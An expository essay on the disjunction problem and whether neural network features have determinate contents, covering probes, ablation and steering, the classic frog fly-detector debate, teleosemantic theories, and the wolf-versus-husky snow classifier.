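# The disjunction problem and the indeterminacy of what neural network features represent

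## What it means for part of a network to represent something

The disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind concerns what makes an internal state stand for one thing and not another. Suppose that a brain state in an animal occurs when a dog is in view, and occasionally when a fox is. The state might mean "dog", with foxes setting it off by mistake, or it might mean "dog or fox", in which case there was no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named the problem in 1984, though others had noticed it earlier, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

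The same choice arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, often report that part of a network represents cats, a bridge, or the truth of a sentence. Their evidence is mostly which inputs activate that part and how the output changes when they alter it. Such evidence tends to fit several contents. A state's content is determinate if some fact makes it the correct one rather than the alternatives, and it is an open question how often the states of a network have determinate contents.

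### Neurons, directions, probes and interventions

A neural network uses arithmetic to turn an input into an output, in stages called layers. A picture enters as numbers for the brightness and colour of its pixels. A text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own list of numbers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, and the last layer produces the output, such as a score for the label "cat" or a probability for each possible next token. The layers in between are hidden layers, and a neuron is one place in the list that a hidden layer produces. The number in that place for a particular input is the neuron's activation, and people say the neuron fires when the number is high. Engineers do not usually choose what a hidden neuron responds to. Its responses are a side effect of training, which adjusts the numbers in the network's arithmetic until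 the outputs improve.

The activations of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a plane, and the activations of a thousand neurons as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space gives each neuron a number. To measure the activations along a direction, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its number and adds the results, which is called taking the dot product. For example, a layer might have two neurons, and the direction might be (0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a cat produces the activations (5, 5), so the dot product is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. A photograph of a car produces (5, 0) and a dot product of 3, and one of a bird produces (0, 5) and a dot product of 4. A cut-off of 5 on the dot product therefore separates the cat from the other two. Neither neuron could do this alone, because the first is just as active for the car and the second is just as active for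 the bird. Researchers use the word "feature" for a neuron or a direction that they treat as one unit.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. In the method described in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from those activations alone. If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the layer carries information about the property. Training a probe this way could produce the direction (0.6, 0.8) and its cut-off.

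A successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. To find out, researchers intervene by changing activations while the network is running and watching the output. In ablation, they remove the direction from an activation. Subtracting 7 times the direction from the cat's (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of 0. In steering, they add the direction. Adding 4 times the direction to the car's (5, 0) gives (7.4, 3.2), which has a reading of 7, the same as the cat's. In patching, they run the network on the car but copy in activations from the run on the cat. If the score for "cat" falls after ablation and rises after steering, the later layers are using the direction.

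Interventions are less precise than they look from the arithmetic, because the same activations carry information about many properties. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of BERT, a language model from 2018, filling the gap in "The man with the children ... at us". The model should prefer "waves" to "wave". It could be relying both on which nouns are singular and on which noun is the verb's subject. An ablation aimed at the first kind of information may also damage the second, in which case we can't tell from a changed answer which kind mattered.

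### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that carries the content, such as the lines on a map, a pattern of firing in a brain, or a direction in a layer. The content is what the vehicle is about, such as a coastline or a cat. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (Williams 2024) cites an influential paper on vision networks that describes features connected by weights, which must be inside the network, and neurons that recognise "dog related features", which must be outside it. What a network represents is a separate question from which part of it does the representing, and the two may need different methods.

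The word "representation" is also used loosely, and in machine learning it can mean any intermediate activations. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a minimal notion on which a state represents anything it carries information about, so that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. They consider the notion useful for much research, but it doesn't allow a state to represent something incorrectly. Their example is a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who reaches left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual state carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, because the flip loses none. Information alone is therefore no reason to say that the wearer's visual system has the position wrong.

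An older distinction between two kinds of meaning makes the same point. Spots mean measles in the sense that, given the right background conditions, anyone with the spots has the disease. The sentence "Colleen has measles" means what it does even when Colleen is well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the first kind natural meaning and notes that it cannot be false. Because thoughts can be false, a theory of thought has to explain the second kind. Fred Dretske, who built a theory of content on information in 1981, used "information" in the same strict sense in which spots mean measles. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, if representing something were the same as carrying information about it in his sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

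Misrepresentation can also explain a model's errors. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying the model took "waltzes" to be a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a state of the model can stand for "verb" when the word is actually a noun. Harding therefore proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it.

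Not everyone accepts the third. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for whether something is a representation need not mention error. This may be right about the test, but anyone who says that a state represents cats in particular still needs the notion of error, because that claim implies that the state is in error when it occurs in response to a fox.

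### Ninety-five cats and five foxes

A unit in an image classifier might fire on 100 pictures in a test set, 95 of cats and 5 of foxes. If its content is "cat", the 5 firings on foxes are errors, but if its content is "cat or fox", none of the firings are.

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Cats reliably cause this unit to fire. Suppose that the five foxes stood in poor light, and that a fox in poor light sets the unit off every time. Such foxes are also reliable causes, so they belong in the content. If the next false alarm, perhaps a striped cushion, is treated the same way, the content becomes "cat, or fox in poor light, or striped cushion". The unit can then never be wrong, because the theory adds the cause of every would-be error to the unit's content. Fodor put the argument in terms of correlation. A disjunction is always at least as probable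 as either of its parts. In this example, when the unit fires, the chance that a cat is present is 95%, and the chance that a cat or a fox is present is 100%.

An obvious reply is that a "cat or fox" detector should fire at more foxes. Suppose the test set has 1,000 pictures, of which 100 show cats, 100 show foxes (only five of them in poor light) and 800 show other things. The unit fires at none of those 800.

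| Candidate content | Share of the unit's firings that it covers | Share of its own cases that set the unit off |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 95% | 95% |
| fox | 5% | 5% |
| cat or fox | 100% | 50% |
| fox in poor light | 5% | 100% |
| cat, or fox in poor light | 100% | 95.2% |

By the last column, "cat" is a much better candidate than "cat or fox", but "fox in poor light" is the best of all, and nobody would propose that as the content of a unit that fires at 95 cats. Another rule is to choose the candidate whose probability rises most when the unit fires. The probability of "cat" rises from 10% to 95%, or 85 points, and that of "cat or fox" rises from 20% to 100%, or 80 points, so the rule selects "cat". If we add 9,000 pictures of furniture, at which the unit does not fire, the rises become 94 points for "cat" and 98 for "cat or fox". The rule now selects "cat or fox", although the unit responds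 to every cat and fox exactly as before.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober systematically studied whether rules of this kind could ever choose "dog" over "dog or fox" as what a state represents, and whether they could ever choose the dog over the retinal state the dog causes. A rule passed a test if even one assignment of probabilities gave the right result. Some of the seven basic rules and 240 combinations of them passed one test, but none passed both. Another rule, which squares the probabilities before comparing them, passed both, but it failed once Roche and Sober required that each of the rival causes make the state more likely. They do not defend that rule as the right theory, and they regard the purely probabilistic approach as unfinished, not refuted. Most philosophers in the debate add something besides probabilities, such as normal viewing conditions, a function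 that evolution or learning has given the state, or dependencies among laws of nature.

Comparing several networks does not settle what any of them represents. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality, citing evidence that different models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that such agreement cannot determine what the models represent. Two networks that responded in the same way to foxes in poor light would agree perfectly, but it would still be unclear whether those responses were errors.

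### Four questions about content

Disagreements about what a unit represents can concern which of its causes activate it in error, how far back along the causal chain its content lies, how finely to distinguish one possible content from another, or which part of the network carries the content. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

Foxes are only one sort of unwanted cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists drugs and electrodes, which might trigger a "dog" state when no dog is present, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which makes a person think of dogs. In a network, the counterpart of the electrode is steering. Not every unwanted cause involves an error, since someone who thinks of a dog on hearing the Fido question has not mistaken the question for a dog.

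Researchers usually sort a state's causes into correct and incorrect ones by appealing to what the state is for. Baker and colleagues discuss a brain area that responds to faces, and suppose that it responds identically to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we consider only the information it carries, the area represents "face or outlet". If its task is to identify other people, its responses to outlets are errors. What counts as an error therefore depends on how one describes the task. The task is fairly clear for an output that engineers trained on the label "cat", but less clear for a neuron ten layers earlier, which has no label of its own.

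Light bounces off a cat into a camera, the camera produces pixels, and the pixels pass through the early layers before the unit fires. A content near the input, such as a pattern of pixels, is proximal, and one further back, such as the animal, is distal. Roche and Sober use timing to separate this question of distance from the disjunction problem. "Cat" and "cat or fox" describe the same moment, while the cat comes before the pixels in the causal chain. Probabilities tend to favour proximal contents. In an ordinary image classifier the same pixels always give the same activation, whether or not a cat was in front of the camera, so the set of pixel patterns that make the unit fire predicts its firing perfectly. Like "cat or fox", a proximal content also removes the errors, since a fox in poor light may really have produced cat-like pixels. Neuroscientists face the same choice with cells in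 the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Baker and colleagues observe that such a cell might represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture.

Candidates for what a state represents can also differ while lying at the same point on the causal chain. The animal in the photograph is a cat, a furry animal and a cat-shaped thing, and it has cat parts. Choosing a point on the chain will not decide between "cat" and "furry animal", because the same object satisfies both at the same moment. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things, and whether the answer lies in the state's relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other states.

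In many cases, a single neuron is a poor candidate for the part of a network that carries a content. The first neuron in the two-neuron layer, taken by itself, looks like a "cat or car" detector, even though the direction (0.6, 0.8) responds to the cat alone. So an apparent disjunction may sometimes come from examining the wrong unit. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond strongly to inputs that seem unrelated. The main reason *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives is that networks have more features to represent than neurons, which leads to superposition, the use of slightly overlapping directions. Researchers look for those directions with sparse autoencoders, second networks that learn a large dictionary of them, but according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the dictionaries are not yet a reliable inventory of what a trained network contains. Williams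 and colleagues doubt that there has to be a single correct inventory.

### Rivals that experiments can separate

Two candidate contents are co-extensive if they apply in the same cases, whether those are the cases in a particular data set or all possible cases. If every cat in a test set is furry and no other furry animal appears in it, "cat" and "furry animal" coincide in the data, but adding a hairless cat or a rabbit would distinguish them. Other pairs coincide in every possible case. Any closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, and the reverse, so no drawing can show whether a unit represents the sides or the angles. Likewise, a picture with a whole cat in it is a picture with a full set of joined-up cat parts. Interventions do not help with these pairs. Ablating the unit may show that the network needs it to sort triangles from other figures, but sorting by sides and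 sorting by angles give the same result for every figure.

Experiments can therefore separate only rival interpretations that coincide in the data and differ elsewhere, and even then the result needs interpreting. A unit that stays silent at a hairless cat may represent furry animals, or it may represent cats and have failed to respond to this one. "Cat" and "cat or fox" are not co-extensive, since a fox falls only under the second, and the test set in the example already includes foxes. Testing more foxes would show more exactly when the unit fires, but not which firings are mistakes.

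How later parts of the network use the unit's firing can be evidence about whether that firing is an error. Philosophers call the later part of a system that uses a state to produce behaviour the state's consumer. Suppose the network labels the five fox pictures "cat", and ablating the unit removes the label. The output is wrong by the standard engineers used to train the network, and the unit is responsible for it, which gives some reason to count the unit's firing as wrong too. If the unit instead feeds only the label "animal", the output is correct for all 100 pictures and that reason no longer applies.

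## The frog's fly detector and the classic theories of content

A standard test case for theories of content comes from an experiment on frogs. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. They held each frog still in front of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, and used a magnet on the outside to move small objects around the inside. Nearly all the fibres belonged to one of four kinds, one kind each for sharp edges, small dark shapes, moving edges and dimming light.

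The fibres for small dark shapes, which the researchers were tempted to call "bug perceivers", became the philosophers' "fly detector". A fibre fired when a dark object up to about 3 degrees wide, roughly two fingers at arm's length, moved into the part of the scene it covered, and it kept firing if the object stopped there. It did not respond to the straight edge of a larger object or to a change in the general lighting. In one demonstration, the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye and got no response. The fibre fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

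Lettvin and colleagues noted that a frog will starve when surrounded by motionless food, but will leap at any object of the right size that moves like an insect or a worm. They named each kind of fibre after the quality that excited it most, much as interpretability researchers often label a neuron after the inputs that activate it most. A name chosen this way doesn't settle which of several things the signal represents.

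Philosophers usually simplify the biology and discuss a single visual state that makes the frog shoot out its tongue. The state might represent a fly, frog food, a small dark moving thing, or a pattern on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Which of these it represents determines when the frog is in error. Suppose the state occurs in all four of the following cases.

| Candidate content | Fly | Edible beetle | Lead pellet | Moving spot projected onto the retina |
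|---|---|---|---|---|
| fly | correct | error | error | error |
| frog food | correct | correct | error | error |
| small dark moving thing | correct | correct | correct | error |
| pattern on the retina | correct | correct | correct | correct |

Recordings can establish that the state occurs in each case. Choosing a row takes a theory of content, and the main theories choose differently.

### Information and learning

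In Dretske's 1981 theory, a state carries the information that a fly is present only if the probability of a fly, given that state, is 1, provided that certain background conditions hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* repeats his example of a doorbell. In a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, a ring carries the information that someone is at the door. A ring would no longer carry that information if people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started ringing them.

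In a pond where every small dark moving thing is a fly, the frog's state carries the information that a fly is present, that a small dark thing is present, and that the retina has a certain pattern on it. If someone throws in some pellets, the state no longer carries the information that a fly is present, but it still carries the other two. The condition therefore doesn't determine which of the three the state represents when there are no pellets, and it allows no errors with or without them.

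To make room for error, Dretske proposed a learning period, during which a teacher makes sure that only dogs, seen in good light, set off the state a child is learning to use for dogs. The information the state carries during those lessons fixes its content, so if a fox sets it off later, that is a mistake. Fodor objected in 1984 that learning has no clear end, and that a clear end would not help anyway. Suppose the child sees her first fox the day after the lessons finish, and it sets off the state. The same fox would have set it off the day before, so the lessons produced a state that responds to both dogs and foxes, and we could just as well say that she learned "dog or fox". Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach "dog" doesn't solve the problem, because that intention has content of its own, and the theory was supposed to explain where content comes from.

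The learning period helps even less with the frog, because Lettvin and colleagues took the operations of its eye to be genetically built in. From 1986 Dretske relied on function instead. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating the fuel level even when it sticks. Similarly, if a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, the state can be wrong. Conditioning is one source of such functions. In the philosopher Stich's summary of the account, an internal state comes to cause a movement because it indicates something, and indicating that thing then becomes its function.

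Dretske himself saw a difficulty and illustrated it with marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim upwards and die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions seem acceptable, since the magnets do the first job by doing the second. Similarly, the frog's eye detects flies by detecting a pattern on the retina.

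Dretske's solution was to require that the animal can go on learning new ways to recognise its target. If it can keep learning new signs of a fly, such as its buzz or smell, then no fixed list of signals accompanies the state, and the fly is what the various signals have in common. The frog's state has only one built-in route to its target, so on this view it has no determinate content. The philosopher Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so the list of signals for any animal's whole life is finite. Dretske could also count the routes that an animal might have learned, but Loewer was unsure that this would work.

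A more serious problem is that the requirement rules out error in any perceptual system that works without learning. By 1988 Dretske had dropped it as a condition on having content and kept it only for content that explains behaviour. That leaves no account of why the frog's built-in detector should represent the fly and not the light from the fly. According to Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, theories that look back to an animal's learning or evolution persistently struggle to give states determinate contents and also leave room for misrepresentation.

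### Dependence among causes

Fodor's own theory, published in 1987 and later revised, makes no use of history. Suppose horses cause a certain state in someone's brain, and a cow on a dark night sometimes causes it too. According to Fodor, cows have this effect only because horses do. If horses stopped causing the state, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause it if cows stopped, perhaps because the person started carrying a lantern. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence. A state means "horse" if it is a law that horses cause it, and if anything else that causes it does so only because horses do, and not the reverse.

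The theory also covers causes that involve no mistake. One of the Gifford Lectures gives the example of the word "cat", which people say when they see a cat and sometimes when they see a picture of one. The picture has this effect only because cats do, so the word means "cat" and not "cat or picture of a cat". Fodor added that the dependence must still hold, not just have held in the past. A bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate because food did so first, but that past dependence doesn't make the salivation mean "food".

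We can apply the test to the frog by imagining that each link breaks in turn. If small dark moving things no longer set off the state, flies wouldn't either, because the eye picks out flies by their size, darkness and movement. If flies turned large and pale, they would stop setting off the state, but pellets would still do so. The fly's effect therefore depends on the effect of small dark things, so "fly" is not the content. The same test also counts against "small dark moving thing". If such things came to look different, they would stop setting off the state, but the old retinal pattern would still set it off if something else caused that pattern. The frog's state would therefore represent a pattern on its retina.

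This result assumes, for simplicity, that only one retinal pattern leads to the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the more realistic case in which many patterns and sounds do. If the link from one pattern to the state is broken, the animal can still cause the state through the others, so its effect does not depend on any single pattern. No pattern's effect depends on the animal's either. No cause is therefore basic, and the theory assigns the state no content.

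Several critics have argued that Fodor's theory assumes what it should explain. If cows can produce a brain state only because horses can, the obvious explanation is that the state means "horse" and the person mistakes the cow for a horse. But that explanation relies on the state's meaning, which the dependence on horses was meant to explain.

A defender can reply that the definition doesn't mention meaning, and that Fodor offered it as a sufficient condition: if the dependence holds, for whatever reason, the state has the content. The frog shows that such a dependence can be explained without mentioning meaning, since optics is enough to explain why flies affect the eye only through their size and colour. But this kind of explanation favours the wrong contents. If a cow sets off the state because it looks like a horse in the dark, then the effects of both animals depend on the effect of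 a horse-like appearance. The charge of circularity therefore seems to shift from the definition to the explanation of the dependence, because a dependence that picks out horses, rather than how they look, still lacks an explanation that doesn't mention meaning.

Electrodes are a further problem for Fodor's condition, because one in the right place would produce the "horse" state even if horses did not. Its effect therefore does not depend on theirs. Since electrodes could probably produce almost any brain state, the condition may hardly ever hold.

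### What natural selection can separate

Dretske's later theory, and those of Millikan and Neander, rely on functions, which must come from something other than someone's intentions. On the usual view, a trait's function is whatever natural selection, or a similar process, selected the trait for. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping kept ancestral animals alive. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, so we can call it defective.

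Fodor argued in 1990 that functions of this kind cannot settle what the frog's state represents. If all flies in the frog's habitat are small dark moving things, and all small dark moving things there are flies, then snapping at one is as good for the frog as snapping at the other. The history of selection fits both descriptions equally well, so no fact about that history makes "fly" the correct one.

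The standard reply is that two properties can always occur together even when only one of them is useful. A heart makes a thumping sound whenever it pumps, but selection favoured the pumping because it fed the tissues and the sound did not. Similarly, even if all the flies in the frog's environment were small dark things and vice versa, being a fly and being small and dark could have contributed differently to the frog's survival.

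This answers Fodor's general argument, but it doesn't settle the case of the frog, as Neander and others pointed out. Selection depended both on the fly being small, dark and moving, which enabled the frog's eye to pick it out, and on its being nutritious, which fed the frog. Neander compares this to an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin. The blood takes up more oxygen, so the antelope can graze on higher ground, eat better and leave more young. Each of these effects helped the gene to spread, so each is a candidate for its function. Selection can exclude a side effect like the thump, but choosing one effect from a chain of useful ones requires a further rule.

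Fodor later relied on properties that coincide by logic, such as having three sides and having three angles. Supporters of functions answer that if two properties have exactly the same causal powers, they may be one property under two descriptions, which would leave only one candidate for what a state represents. If their powers differ, as those of hearts and kidneys do, selection could favour a response to one even if every animal that has one also has the other.

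### Food or a small dark thing

Millikan's rule starts with the consumer of the visual state, which in the frog is the system that aims the tongue. In the past, this system's use of the state helped a frog survive only when there was food where the tongue landed, because a small dark thing that was not food did the frog no good. The state therefore represents frog food. Unlike Dretske, Millikan does not require the state to have been reliable, only that food was there often enough for the response to help frogs survive. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a similar analysis of monkeys' alarm calls, in which the behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines what it means.

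On those occasions the frog needed not only food but also oxygen, gravity, a fly that carried no infection, and no crow nearby. Critics have asked why the content is not "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan answers that content includes only conditions that vary with the state according to some rule. This excludes oxygen and gravity, which are always present, but it less clearly excludes crows and infections, which are not.

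Paul Pietroski raised a different objection using imaginary animals called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation and climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it takes the climbers away from them. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents the absence of snorf rather than red, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

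Millikan accepts this result. She argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it, since otherwise a tortoise, whose eyes cannot respond to nutritional value, could never represent something as food. Carolyn Price, another defender, adds that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than looking at flowers. Pietroski's own test still seems to need an answer. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would run eagerly towards it. This is easy to explain if their state represents red, but if it represents the absence of snorf, we have to say that the kimu have made a fatal mistake about something they cannot detect.

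Neander's rule instead starts with the system that produces the state. Part of a visual system's job is to respond to things by going into particular states, and a state represents whatever the system was supposed to respond to. Selection can favour only responses that a system has. No frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value, so the rule excludes "frog food" as the content of the frog's state, and for the same reason the kimu's state represents red.

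The eye responds both to small dark things and to patterns of light on the retina, so two candidates remain. Neander takes the content to be "small dark moving thing", because the eye responded to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not vice versa. She argues that this fits the science of vision, in which a visual system represents the visible surface of an object before it represents anything hidden.

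One worry about this answer is that it makes the frog too hard to fool, since a frog that swallows a lead pellet has represented it correctly. Neander replies that frogs can still make errors. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs, which are neither small nor prey. On this account, the frog that swallows a pellet is unlucky but has not misperceived it. This is a reasonable description of the frog's eye, but some other part of the theory has to explain the frog's mistake about food. Neander's account also applies only to perception, because many thoughts are about things that cannot cause them, such as tomorrow.

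Withrington's theory in *Frogs recognize prey* (2024) combines the two approaches. Withrington later extended it to animal signals, still starting from the benefit to the receiver but adding, following Neander, that what a signal represents must also be among the causes that elicit it.

### Functions without ancestors

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows functions to come from sources other than evolution. In the main cases, an outcome is one of a system's "task functions" if the system reaches it robustly, from different starting points and in varied conditions, and if some process has stabilised the behaviour that leads to it. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to the organism's survival. Shea suggests that cognitive scientists usually count these outcomes as successes when they explain an animal's behaviour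 by what it represented correctly. A state's content then depends on which of its relations to the world, such as a correlation, best explains how the system achieves these outcomes.

The frog catches insects at many positions and in many lights, and evolution has stabilised this behaviour because it feeds the frog. The frog's visual state correlates with both small dark things and food. The correlation with food explains directly how the frog gets fed, while the correlation with small dark things explains it only because such things are usually food, so this reasoning favours "frog food" as the content. Catching small dark things would not have sustained the behaviour if they had contained no food, which answers the objection that this might be the frog's task because the frog does it just as robustly. Shea asks how much determinacy is appropriate, which allows for some candidate contents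 that the theory does not distinguish.

All theories that rely on history face an objection named after Swampman, a character Donald Davidson invented in 1987. Swampman is an exact physical duplicate of Davidson, formed when particles collide by chance. He talks as Davidson does, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on these theories no part of him has a function and none of his brain states has content. Similarly, a frog formed by chance would catch flies as well as ordinary frogs do, but on these theories it would not represent them as anything.

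Some philosophers reply that our intuitions about such cases are untrustworthy. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. He argued that the gauge isn't failing to do its job, because nobody designed it to do anything, even though we want to call it broken. Others point out that a liquid could look and taste like water but not be water, because its chemical make-up was different. Likewise, a state could look like a thought and not be one, if having the right history is part of what a thought is.

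Both replies are awkward for anyone who thinks Swampman would be conscious. If he has a sensation of red, something presumably seems red to him, and that already looks like content. Shea's wider list of processes reduces the problem, because feedback would soon start to shape Swampman's behaviour and give him functions, but he would still have none in his first moment, when he behaves exactly like Davidson.

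The objection applies to neural networks less often than one might expect, because a network with weights copied from a trained network inherits that network's training history. Only a network whose weights matched a trained network's by accident would be a swamp network.

### Whether anything further separates the candidates

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks it is a mistake to search for the right row of the table. In his view, we attribute contents to an animal to make sense of what it does and to predict what it will do next. If two attributions do this equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct. Dennett links this position to Quine's argument about translation.

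Dennett imagined moving frogs from the wild to a zoo with no flies, where the keepers feed them by launching food pellets past them. The frogs catch the pellets with the same eyes and tongues. After enough generations, selection for catching pellets will have maintained the detector, and we might call it a pellet detector, though its content didn't change on any particular day. On Dennett's view, once we know what the frogs respond to, what feeds them and which of them breed, there is nothing else to discover about what the state really means.

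*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* resists this conclusion. It discusses neurons known as TSDNs, which could represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. People may disagree about which of these the neurons represent, but they are reluctant to accept that the content is indeterminate. If it is, the same is probably true of many unconscious states in humans, which seems to conflict with good theories in cognitive science. Papineau's view might limit the problem, since he holds that content is indeterminate in creatures that lack separate beliefs and desires, which may include frogs but not people.

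That limit still requires a theory that works for people. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan wrote that none of the accounts based on information or biological function is enough to pick out the fine-grained contents we assume mental representations have. Dennett's position still allows some candidates to be better than others. If "fly" leads us to expect that a frog will ignore a pellet, and the frog doesn't ignore it, then "fly" is a worse attribution, even if there is no single best one.

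### What each theory would have a researcher measure

The image classifier unit described earlier fires at 95 cats and at five foxes seen in poor light. On Dretske's first theory, a researcher should measure causes and correlations, including how probable a cat is when the unit fires and under what conditions that probability reaches 1. The results would show that the unit's firing guarantees a cat only in good light, which leaves open whether the foxes are errors or part of what the unit represents.

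To test for the dependence that Fodor's theory requires, a researcher would alter the network so that cats no longer activate the unit, check whether foxes still do, and then try the reverse. If removing the response to cats also removes the response to foxes, but not the other way round, that favours "cat". The result may depend on how the network is altered. A change that makes the unit ignore pointed ears could remove both responses, which would suggest that the basic cause is ears rather than cats. Steering would break the dependence in any case, since it can raise the unit's activation regardless of how the unit responds to cats.

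If a unit's content depends on its function, its training history is evidence of what it represents. A researcher following Neander would identify the image properties the unit responds to, and ask which of those responses training strengthened because they improved the output. One could retrain the network without any foxes, or with cats that have no pointed ears, and see whether a similar unit develops. But training may not have included the disputed case. A reader of *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I*, a post that presents the problem to interpretability researchers, suggested that our ancestors may never have seen a cow at night. If so, natural selection never acted against a horse detector that also responds to cows at night.

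On Millikan's account, the important evidence is how later layers use the unit's activation and what had to be true of the picture for that use to lower the error in training. If the later layers turn the activation into the label "cat", the picture had to contain a cat. Another reader of the post suggested a related test, in which the response to the cow is a mistake if it leads the observer to predict wrongly what a torch will reveal. Shea's account needs both kinds of evidence, because the researcher has to establish first which outputs training stabilised and then which correlation explains the network's success in producing them.

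These measurements assume that a single unit has a function. A third reader of the post doubted this, because training rewards the output of the whole network. A network could recognise objects perfectly with units that each respond to a horse, a cow at night, a submarine or the back leg of a tarantula, if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. For a language model, it is also unclear whether training on text gives its states functions that concern the world at all.

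## Image classifiers that detect snow instead of wolves

When an image classifier outputs the wrong label, it hasn't necessarily misrepresented anything. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a well-known example, in which they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then fitted a simple classifier to the activations these photographs produced in an early layer of Inception, a vision network that Google had already trained. On 60 more photographs, the classifier output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

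To test whether people would notice the fault, the researchers showed ten of the classifier's outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight outputs were correct, and the other two misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs again, this time with marks on the areas that had most influenced each output. Afterwards, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the background. Because the researchers introduced the fault deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how common such faults are.

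### What the "wolf" output stands for

When the classifier outputs "wolf" for a husky in snow, it could be misrepresenting the husky as a wolf, or its "wolf" state could represent snow, in which case the state is correct. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, takes the second view, that "wolf" designates snow for such a system. Wolves and snow always appeared together in the training pictures, so a learner that took "wolf" to be the word for snow would have labeled all 20 correctly.

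The two descriptions may both be true, of different parts of the system. The people who labelled the photographs used "wolf" to mean the animal, so that output is wrong for a husky. The activations behind the output could still correctly represent snow. Theories of function might disagree about what the activations represent, because in training they helped produce a label for wolves, but the network could respond only to how the pictures looked.

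"Snow" is also only one description of what the classifier responds to. Testing the classifier on new photographs can distinguish this description from others, because each predicts different outputs.

| New photograph | Output if it responds to wolves | Output if it responds to snow | Output if it responds to a pale area at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf on grass | wolf | husky | husky |
| husky on snow | husky | wolf | wolf |
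| husky on pale sand | husky | husky | wolf |
| wolf on dark rock, snowy peaks behind | wolf | wolf | husky |

The results on the 60 photographs rule out the first candidate. The remark about light backgrounds suggests that the third may be more accurate than the second, so the classifier may not be detecting snow specifically.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

People can see what misled the wolf classifier, but they usually can't see what misleads a classifier in an adversarial image. To make such an image, a researcher works out how each pixel's brightness affects the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that increases the error. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) discusses an example in which a change too small for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many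 adversarial images also fooled networks they weren't made for, and those networks gave the same wrong label. Researchers had first expected each image to fool only the network it was made for.

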